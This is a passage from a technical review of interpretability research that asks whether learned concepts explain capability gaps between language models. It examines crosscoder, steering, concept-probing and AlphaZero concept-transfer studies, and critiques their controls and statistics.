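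They score one model at a time, but their approach could be extended to divide the gap between two models exactly. Suppose that "fractions" accounts for 75 percent of the feature activity on a question and "triangles" for 25 percent. If only the stronger model answers correctly, fractions would receive 0.75 points and triangles 0.25. These amounts, added up over all the questions, would equal the whole gap. But a feature for the words "how many" would also receive a share, and the division would be the same if the weaker model had understood the fractions perfectly and made a subtraction error, or had run out of tokens before writing its answer.

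Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, start from the difference in performance and look for the kinds of text that produce it. Their method finds groups of words in context that one model generates more easily than another, such as "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. This locates a difference much more precisely than an average score does. It describes the text on which two models differ, but researchers would still have to find out what inside the models causes the difference.

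### Teaching concepts and measuring the gain

Probes trained on a model's activations give a more direct measure of what it represents. Boughorbel and colleagues tried them on small models with about 100 datasets, but even these models did so well that the probes revealed little. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) had more success by choosing concepts for a single task in advance.

The task is to decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Rahman and colleagues chose seven concepts that matter for common flaws, such as allocating memory, freeing it, and checking that an index is within bounds. A program-analysis tool labels every statement with the concepts it contains, so the meaning of each feature is known.

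The researchers trained nine open models, each with three to eight billion parameters, in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning taught a model only to give the verdict. ConceptCoder also taught it to recognise the seven concepts, and used its predictions of them to reach the verdict. The researchers then used probes to measure how well each trained version represented the concepts. They scored both the probes and the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of real cases found, and is given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

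Models that gained more on the concepts also tended to gain more on the task. On a dataset with four types of flaw, Magicoder-7B gained 39.7 points on the concepts and 10.5 on the task, while CodeGemma-7B gained 10.3 and 4.7. Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the pattern, and the researchers give no correlation coefficient. On a broader dataset with 134 types of flaw, CodeGemma gained about three times as much on the concepts (32.8 points) but about the same on the task (4.6). Gains on the broader dataset were generally smaller, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a one-point gain on the concepts doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on the task.

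Rahman and colleagues also trained three of the models with one concept, then two, and so on up to seven. Performance rose overall as they added concepts, with a large jump from one to two. They added the concepts in a single random order, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. They suggest that some concepts may help only in combination, in which case there would be no unique way to divide the gain among them.

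Their most informative experiment trained the models on concepts that have little to do with security flaws, such as the start of a loop or the assignment of a constant. These are the average task scores over the nine models, calculated from the individual results:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | With irrelevant concepts | With relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of flaw | 66.1 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
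| 134 types of flaw | 55.1 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

Irrelevant concepts produced about three quarters of the gain on both datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to classify statements at all rather than from knowing about memory or bounds. The security concepts do add something, since all nine models scored higher with them than with the irrelevant concepts on both datasets. Without the irrelevant concepts for comparison, one would have credited the security concepts with the whole improvement.

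### Why a count doesn't convert into points

Features differ greatly in how much they affect a score. A single feature that makes a model finish its answers could add more points to a mathematics score than a hundred features for particular theorems. Counting features gives them all the same weight. Researchers can find the right weights only by intervening on the features and measuring the effect on the score.

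The count also depends on the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for refusing dangerous requests, while a larger one has separate features for weapons, drugs and poisons. The number of safety features would triple without any change in the model.

Counts across thousands of features and several training runs could show which kinds of representation change most during training. They could also suggest predictions to test. For example, if SimPO weakened hallucination detection, the SimPO version should invent facts more often than the instruction-tuned one. Boughorbel and colleagues report no such test.

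## Do interventions show that the concepts cause the gap?

Interventions have shown that some features affect how well a model performs, but not yet that newly learned concepts account for a capability gap. Two experiments, one by Shi and colleagues and one on tool use, test this directly with crosscoders. Neither reports a comparison with random features, so it is hard to tell how much of each effect depends on the particular features chosen. Experiments with better controls have closed large parts of some gaps, but those gaps were often mostly differences in propensity rather than capability.

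### The test and its control

To test whether a set of features explains a gap, researchers remove the features from the stronger model and add them to the weaker one. They calculate the share of the gap recovered by dividing the weaker model's gain by the original difference. Burns and colleagues introduced this ratio in 2023 as "performance gap recovered", according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). They used it to measure how well a strong model learns from a weak model's labels.

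Part of any gain may come from disturbing the model, whichever features are added. For example, adding almost any vector might make a rambling model stop and give its answer. Researchers therefore need to repeat the experiment with random features and subtract the result. Suppose the base model scores 26, the trained model scores 77, and adding the chosen features lifts the base model to 50. The gross share of the gap recovered is 24/51, or 47 percent. If the same number of random features at the same strength lifts the base model to 34, they recover 8/51, or 16 percent, so the net share is 31 percent.

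Comparing a steering vector with alternatives can change the conclusion drawn from an intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the steering vector for a task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and the best alternative had an effect of 0.085. In a second model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.544, but a vector for a different task had a larger effect, 0.665.

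Researchers should compare the chosen set of features with many random sets to see how unusual its effect is. One random set isn't enough, because some random sets do well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of a ranked list of features and replaced the rest with random ones from nearby ranks. Some of these partly random sets steered the model better than the original list.

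Even when an intervention recovers a large net share of the gap, it may have changed the model's propensity rather than its capability. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports the share recovered (the "correction rate") for base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tests included instructions to avoid commas or to add a title. The base models often scored near zero, and adding one vector at one layer brought them close to the instruction-tuned models, or slightly above them. The vector clearly caused the improvement, but the base models could surely write a sentence without a comma before it was added.

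### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

Shi and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves a model's answers about science and common sense. They compared two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the same 47,000 problems. One is the reinforcement-learning version described earlier, and the other learned to imitate correct worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

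| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 |

Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning produced a large gain only on CommonsenseQA and SciQ. The gain on HeadQA was one point, which leaves very little to explain. The base model scored 20.1 on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give with five options per question. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6, so the newer base model may well have known many of the answers but failed to select them in the way the test requires. When Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, its CommonsenseQA score fell slightly, to 76.1.

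To check directly whether both kinds of training had added the same feature, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all three versions, with one set of features and a decoder for each version. A feature's attribution score for a model is its decoder norm in that model divided by the sum of its norms in all three. A feature with norms of 1, 1 and 2 has a score of 0.5 for the third model, and a feature that all three use equally has a score of one third for each.

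Imitation produced many features with high scores for the imitation model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer features of its own, which is the main evidence that it mostly reweights existing ones. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, with two-model crosscoders, in a Llama model.

The contrast may partly come from the method. Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and did not check its features with latent scaling. In tests by Minder and colleagues, that penalty produced mostly false model-specific features. Shi and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. A higher learning rate changes a model more at each step, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of training, though they intended it to.

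### How they chose the features

The features they went on to test were not the ones specific to reinforcement learning. They selected them by how much more active they were in the trained model:

1. For each of the five non-mathematical tests, they kept only the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning version got right.
2. They recorded each model's activations at the last token and used that model's part of the encoder to calculate the strength of every feature.
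3. They averaged the difference in strength between the two models, and kept features that scored above 20 percent of the highest value for that test.
4. They kept only the features that passed on all five tests.

This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, which Shi and colleagues call generalization-controlling features. They see the large overlap between tests, above 80 percent in places, as a sign that the features don't depend on the subject.

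A simpler explanation for the overlap is that all five tests are multiple-choice, so the features they share may concern choosing from a list of options. The selection also has no contrasting group, so a feature that reinforcement learning strengthened on every question, including those both models got right, would pass as easily as one linked to the improvement. And the paper does not say what any of the 50 features represents, so the interventions may tell us something about these directions in activation space, but they don't yet explain the gap in terms of concepts.

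### Gains on questions the base model had failed

Shi and colleagues set the selected features to zero in the trained model and to a fixed strength of 3.0 in the base model. They also ran two tests they had not used to select the features, LogiQA on logical reasoning and PIQA on everyday physical knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the base model's answer became right, and the percentage on which the trained model's answer became wrong. The paper does not compare these results with guessing, so the guessing rates here are calculated separately from the number of answer options.

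| Test | Guessing | Base model gains, 4B | Base model gains, 7B | Trained model loses, 4B | Trained model loses, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| SciQ | 25 | 38.0 | 55.6 | 14.0 | 44.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LogiQA (new) | 25 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
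| PIQA (new) | 50 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 11.8 |

Every intervention worked in the expected direction, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because Shi and colleagues measured the effects only on questions that the base model had got wrong and the trained model had got right. The base model therefore started at zero and the trained model at 100 percent, so no intervention could lower the base model's score or raise the trained model's. Even an intervention that made both models pick at random among four options would raise the base model's score by 25 points and lower the trained model's by 75.

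Seven of the ten gains on the original tests are above the guessing rate. For the 4B model, every gain except the one on HeadQA is clearly above it. For the 7B model, the gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are well above it, and the gain on CommonsenseQA is slightly above it. None of the four gains on the new tests is above the guessing rate, although Shi and colleagues present those tests as evidence that the features support generalisation of all kinds.

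The problem is easiest to see on PIQA, where each question has only two options. If the base model was wrong, any change of answer makes it right. A gain of 28.2 percent on PIQA means that the intervention changed 28.2 percent of the answers, which could happen even if the features had nothing to do with physical knowledge.

Guessing is only a rough baseline, and random features could do better or worse. The base model may have ranked the right answer a close second on many of these questions, so a small disturbance in almost any direction would often produce it. But a weak disturbance might also change few answers and gain much less than 25 percent. Judging whether the gain of 36.3 on OpenBookQA is impressive would require an experiment with random features, matched for number and strength. The paper reports no such experiment. It also doesn't give the number of questions behind each percentage,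 so readers can't calculate margins of error.

The design also doesn't show whether the interventions harm the base model's correct answers. Suppose a science test has 1,000 questions, the base model gets 785 right, and 150 of the others are in the selected group. A gain of 38 percent on that group adds 57 right answers. If the same intervention spoils a tenth of the 785, the model loses about 79 right answers, and its overall score falls by about two percentage points. Shi and colleagues do not report scores on whole tests after the interventions, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gap any intervention closes.

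### One feature and 65 points of tool use

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* reports an even larger effect from a single feature. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools, which means writing a structured request that names a program and gives its inputs. The researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. Of these, 36 reserved some features for each model and 12 were standard.

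The main measure, "tool correctness", is the share of responses that name one of the tools listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request.

Tool correctness rose before the researchers steered anything. When they replaced the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, it went from 19 percent to an average of 50.1 percent on 100 prompts. All 48 crosscoders raised it, by between 7 and 64 points. A perfect reconstruction would have left the score unchanged, so the gain must come from the crosscoders' errors. The researchers suggest that the crosscoders discard noise and keep what matters for tool use. Alternatively, the reconstruction may pull the activations towards those typical of a tool call, because half of the training samples were examples of tool use.

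The steering experiment ranked the features reserved for the trained model by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. It then multiplied the top feature's strength by 32 while the trained model ran. Tool correctness rose by 65 percentage points, a net gain of 26 out of 40 prompts.

This is the largest gain the researchers found when they varied the number of features and the strength. With only 40 prompts per combination, some gains will be high by luck, and picking the largest favours those. The published 95 percent interval, from 47.9 to 82.1, does not account for this selection. Across 30 combinations, the average gain from features reserved for the trained model was 24.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that they have not repeated the best results on new prompts.

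The baseline for the 65-point gain is also unclear. On the 100 prompts, reconstruction alone with the same crosscoder had already raised the score to 57 percent, which leaves room for at most 43 more points. Either the 40 prompts were much harder or the steering gain is measured from the original model. The researchers' worked example uses the reconstructed model as the "before" case, but they don't report that model's score on the 40 prompts.

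Features that were not reserved for the trained model also raised the score. Five shared features raised it by 47.5 points and 38 raised it by 62.5, while 33 features from a standard crosscoder raised it by 70. A single reserved feature was enough, though, and in matched settings reserved features gained 10.5 points more than shared features on average. This supports the claim that the reserved part concentrates the signal for tool calls, but the signal is also present in features that both models share.

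Features reserved for the base model had no effect, which was guaranteed because their directions in the trained model are fixed at zero. The researchers describe this as a check that their code works. They report no comparison with random directions of the same length.

### What the tool-use feature does

The researchers describe their strongest features as detectors of structural templates. The feature behind the 65 points activates on formatting such as the marker that opens a tool call, and its automatic label describes a dialogue structure in which a response follows a tool call.

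In one of the paper's examples, the prompt listed seven functions for handling lists and text, but the user's request was missing or unclear. Without steering, the model asked what the user wanted. When steering amplified the concept, the model made up a user who wanted to split the numbers 1 to 5 into chunks of two, and called the right function for that request. The first response counted as a failure and the second as a success, though most users would prefer the first.

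The base model's tool correctness also rose, from 0 to 6.8 percent, when the researchers passed its activations through the crosscoders, an effect they call "capability spillover". This is 36 percent of the original 19-point gap. But the base model never produced a correctly formatted tool call, and only named suitable tools in ordinary text. The researchers hadn't added any chosen concept to it, so the 36 percent does not measure how much of the gap a concept explains.

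The base model's original score of zero is also a poor measure of its ability, because the researchers didn't search for a prompt that would improve its tool use. Similar models have scored much higher on another tool-use test, API-Bank. In *ToolRL* (2025), which introduced the training method, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 51.59 percent before that training. *MATCH* (2026) reports 67.00 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after it. The tests differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with 19 percent. But the low starting score suggests that the study's conditions, such as a limit of 200 tokens per response, may have held the trained model back considerably. Steering may have partly made up for that.

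In their limitations section, the researchers say they use "capability" as shorthand for reliably producing structured tool calls, and do not claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability it wholly lacked. They say their measures concern propensity under a fixed prompt. Read this way, the study shows that one feature can make a trained model much more likely to write a tool call. The intervention made the stronger model do more of what it already did, so it doesn't show what separates that model from the weaker one.

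### A hybrid that recovers three quarters of the gap

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran the addition test on whole benchmarks with several controls. Thinking models are trained to reason at length before they answer. For each thinking model, they trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the model's sentences to sort its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. They then learned a vector for each category that moves the base model towards that kind of step.

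They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the thinking model processes the same text. Where the two models would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder identifies the category from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model.

Across four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the gap on three mathematics tests while steering only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter pair on MATH500, the hybrid recovered about half of the gap, scoring 75.7 against 63.9 for the base model and 87.6 for the thinking model. For the smallest pair, the hybrid recovered 107 percent of the gap on one test, because it happened to score slightly higher than the thinking model and the gap was under ten points.

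Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on a small and a large pair, for which the full method recovered about 77 percent on two of the tests:

| Change to the method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| None | about 77% |
| Random category each time | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions in the text | −8% and 28% |

The random vectors made the base model worse, so subtracting their result would inflate the net share to 90 percent or more. The random category is a stricter control because its vectors were trained to imitate the thinking model. Subtracting its result leaves a net share of roughly 50 to 57 percent, which depends on matching the vector to the kind of reasoning step.

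This is much better evidence than a gain on selected questions, but it doesn't show that the whole effect comes from concepts added to the base model. The hybrid depends on the thinking model throughout, and some of that model's skill may lie in choosing which category to apply and when. Venhoff and colleagues similarly think that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. For models trained by imitation, the hybrid recovered only 11 percent of the gap.

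### Features that matter but don't transfer

Removing features and adding them can give very different results, even for the same features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tests a small set of arithmetic-reasoning features in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only about two points. Removing a set of formatting features changed GSM8K accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the features for arithmetic.

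Adding these features to the base model was much less successful. The best attempt gained 6 points, or 18 percent of the roughly 34 points gained through reinforcement learning. The researchers observed that the features stay active while the trained model works through a problem, but fade in the base model. They suggest that a fixed addition can't reproduce a computation that has to be sustained and adjusted from step to step.

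The same study had more success with formatting features. Adding the ones that training had strengthened raised the base model's strict score, which requires the right answer inside a particular wrapper, from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. On a lenient score that ignores the wrapper, the base model scored 27.5, the steered model 33.3 and the trained model 30.8, and the differences are within the margins of error. The experiment would therefore seem to explain all of the gap in mathematical ability under strict scoring, but almost none of it under lenient scoring.

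In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found a similar divide without using features. As a language model reads, it stores information about each token for later use. They copied this stored information from a fine-tuned model into the base model, for 12 trained behaviours in each of three models. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting structured records and parsing sentences mostly did not. One skill, converting Georgian and Hungarian spelling into pronunciation, transferred in part. The skills seemed to depend on what the fine-tuned model computes while writing its answer, which the information stored from the prompt can't supply.

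They also found that a removal test can mislead. When they gave the fine-tuned models the base model's stored information throughout the parsing task, 17 to 41 percent of the responses broke down into repetition. A drop in score for this reason is weak evidence that the model has lost a particular skill, so researchers need to check that the responses still make sense.

An intervention may transfer most of a gain and still leave the concepts unidentified. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers copied part of a fine-tuned model's activations into a base model. When they copied only the part in a plane whose geometry they could interpret, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. It rose to 73.0 percent when they instead copied the activations along a small number of directions chosen to capture the difference between the two models. Nearly all of the gain they could transfer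 therefore came from activations they had no interpretation for.

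## Was the concept missing from the weaker model, or present but unused?

Reinforcement learning often improves a base model by making it use reasoning steps it can already perform. Other capability gaps may have a different cause. The weaker model may lack a concept but learn it quickly from examples, or it may be too small to keep the concept during ordinary training. To tell these cases apart, researchers can look at what it takes to improve the weaker model:

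| Case | What researchers do to the weaker model | Result that supports the case |
|---|---|---|
| Present but unused | Switch on its own directions, or give it a better cue, without further training | It improves |
| Missing but learnable | Train it on examples of the concept | It improves, and switching on its own directions had not helped |
| Not retained at its size | Train it for much longer on the stronger model's data | It still fails |

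Researchers should first try to bring the concept out without training, because a model that improves after training on examples may have had the concept all along. The last two cases can overlap, since a small model may never pick up a rare skill from general text, however long it trains, but still learn it from a concentrated set of examples.

### Constructive model diffing

Venhoff and colleagues made the most thorough test for concepts that are present but unused. Their hybrid of a base model and a thinking model recovered about three quarters of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. They call the method constructive model diffing, because it tries to build the difference between two models out of understandable parts and then checks how well the result performs. The parts are the vectors that steer the base model wherever the two models disagree about the next token.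 Venhoff and colleagues made them in two steps:

1. **Sort the reasoning steps.** The thinking model answers 12,102 exam questions, which gives about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. The researchers average the activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. It has so few features, and allows only three per sentence, that each feature has to stand for a broad kind of step. A language model then names the features, for example "problem decomposition" or "generating candidate answers".
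2. **Learn a vector for each kind of step.** The base model reads the thinking model's solutions to 9,794 other questions. Wherever the base model would have written a different next token, the autoencoder assigns the position to a category. Training then finds one vector per category that makes the base model more likely to write the thinking model's token. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.

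The category names seem reasonable. For one model, a person labeled all 15 categories without seeing the labels a language model had generated. Eight of the labels matched fully and six matched partly. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject ("calculate physical properties"), while the language model tended to name the kind of step ("applying known formulas").

The share of the gap recovered varied greatly with the kind of training and the difficulty of the test:

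| Base model | Training of the thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
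| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed nearly the whole gap in grade-school mathematics but only about half of it on harder problems. The published average of 11 percent for imitation matches these results only if it includes the model trained both ways. The four models trained only by imitation average about 8 percent.

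The fairest comparison between the two kinds of training uses Qwen2.5-32B, because both thinking models started from it and ended with similar scores. On MATH500, the hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap for reinforcement learning, but only 5.4 points of the 36.5-point gap for imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, also teaches new steps. But they acknowledge that their way of finding vectors may work less well for imitation, so failing to switch a concept on is weak evidence that it's missing.

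### What the thinking model still supplies

The hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model has everything it needs, because the thinking model also contributes. The thinking model's solutions were the training target for the vectors and for the network that sets their strength. During the test, the thinking model also chose where to intervene and which vector to use, and the hybrid did much worse with vectors chosen at random. With random vectors and random categories, it did slightly worse than the base model, so the strength settings alone didn't help.

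The thinking model may pass on judgements to the hybrid. It probably doesn't pass on answers because, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, the hybrid steers too few tokens for that. In one of their examples, the hybrid has to find the largest possible value of an expression and first gets 1. It then writes that this seems too low, tries other values and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model can evidently carry out such a check once something prompts it. But if the thinking model's activations determined when the check happened, the recognition that something was wrong came from the thinking model.

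The prompts also differed. The thinking models received an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only the question and a request to answer it. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but the measured gap therefore probably includes some points that a better prompt would have recovered. One sign of this is that the base Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 on MATH500, below the 63.9 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

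### Cues that need no stronger model

A stricter test would be to improve the base model without help from the stronger one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* comes close. The researchers listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, had it answer 30 practice problems 16 times with each opening, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. They did this without the correct answers or the trained model.

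For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised the base model's MATH500 score from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. In the researchers' own run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. For this pair, nearly the whole gap comes from reasoning that the base model could already do but usually didn't start.

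The researchers also traced the reasoning to the later part of Olmo's initial training, where 83 percent of the artificially generated reasoning examples began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this part of the training. Answers that opened with "Chicken" then scored 37.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 2.4 percent when the data was unchanged. So the base model had learned this way of reasoning from examples before any reinforcement learning.

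On harder problems, a cue does much less. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 91% |
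| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

About half of the gain doesn't require the trained model's choice of words. The other half seems to depend on knowing what to write at particular points, which the researchers couldn't capture in a simple rule. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new section after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. In the successful answers they examined, three quarters of the trained model's substitutions were ordinary changes of wording.

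Given 256 tries per problem, though, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent. The base model can therefore produce most of the solutions, but it rarely chooses the right steps. Whether it is missing a concept depends on what counts as a concept. It has the reasoning steps, but it may lack a reliable sense of when to use each one.

### The "wait" features

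Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to find out what leads up to it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. They wanted to know how far the probability of "wait" would fall if each of the 32,768 features were zero. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they used an approximation:

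contribution of feature *i* ≈ *f*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *g*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength, *d*ᵢ is its direction in the reasoning model, and *g* is how the probability of "wait" changes with each activation. If a feature has strength 3 and *d*ᵢ · *g* is 0.02, removing the feature should lower the probability by about 0.06.

Researchers studied the 50 features that most promoted the word "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. The base model shared many features in both groups. Features specific to the reasoning model were more common in the suppressing group. When the researchers amplified suppressing features on an example problem, the model did things like return to its first approach or express uncertainty. Amplifying the promoting features often just made it repeat "wait".

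These results don't show whether the base model has the same concepts. Troitskii and colleagues steered only the reasoning model, and they used the L1 penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model, so they advise caution about classifying features this way. The features also have no clear link to the capability gap. Baseline accuracy on 100 MATH500 problems was 81 percent. Amplifying four features one at a time gave accuracies of 84, 81, 79 and 61 percent, and made the answers 21 to 45 percent longer.

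*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models more directly. Both models read text written by the reasoning model, and the researchers recorded their activations shortly before the points where the text backtracked, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting each model's average activation from these recordings gave a "backtracking" direction for that model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

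Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either that direction or the reasoning model's own to the base model had no such effect. So the base model represents something relevant to backtracking but doesn't use it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing representation.

This result falls between the first two cases in the table. A researcher who only looked for the representation would say that the base model has the concept, while one who only tried steering would say that it doesn't. Training may have linked a representation the base model already had to a response. However, it is unclear what the direction represents in the base model, since it is active through much of the text and doesn't reliably predict backtracking. Ward and colleagues think that it is only one part of the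 mechanism.

### Concepts that an earlier AlphaZero could learn

The best example of teaching concepts to a weaker model comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They checked that a concept was useful by teaching it to an earlier version of the program.

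They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent in games between them. AlphaZero probably learned the knowledge that matters in these positions late in training.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the best continuation with worse ones and looked for a direction *v* that separates them:

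minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse continuations. The constraint requires the concept to be more strongly present throughout the better plan than in the worse one. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum makes most entries of *v* zero, which should remove irrelevant information. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the constraint, so the actual calculation presumably also requires a margin between the two plans.

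This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues kept only those that passed two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions in which it separated the best plan from a worse one. They then searched AlphaZero's training for the latest version that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of these positions. They trained this version, the student, to match the final version's preferences on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

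The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the main patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, and about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

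After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students matched the final version's moves as often as versions given 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This control was needed because training on any examples from a stronger player might help.

But the students that studied a concept also did better than the control group on random positions. The chosen positions may therefore have been better teaching material in general, and some of the improvement may not come from the particular concept.

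The experiment also doesn't show that the students lacked the concepts at the start. Schut and colleagues chose the students by their moves and did not report looking for the concepts in the students' activations. A student might have represented a concept but given it too little weight when choosing a move. Switching on the concept's direction in the student before the experiment's training would have tested this. We also don't know how much of the difference in playing strength the concepts explain, because the researchers measured agreement on moves, not the students' ratings.

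### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

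| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it back to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

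Overall, the players' scores rose from 25 to 47 percent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The improvement is probably real, but much less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

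It's harder to say what the players learned, because the human experiment lacks the control used for the students, and no group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

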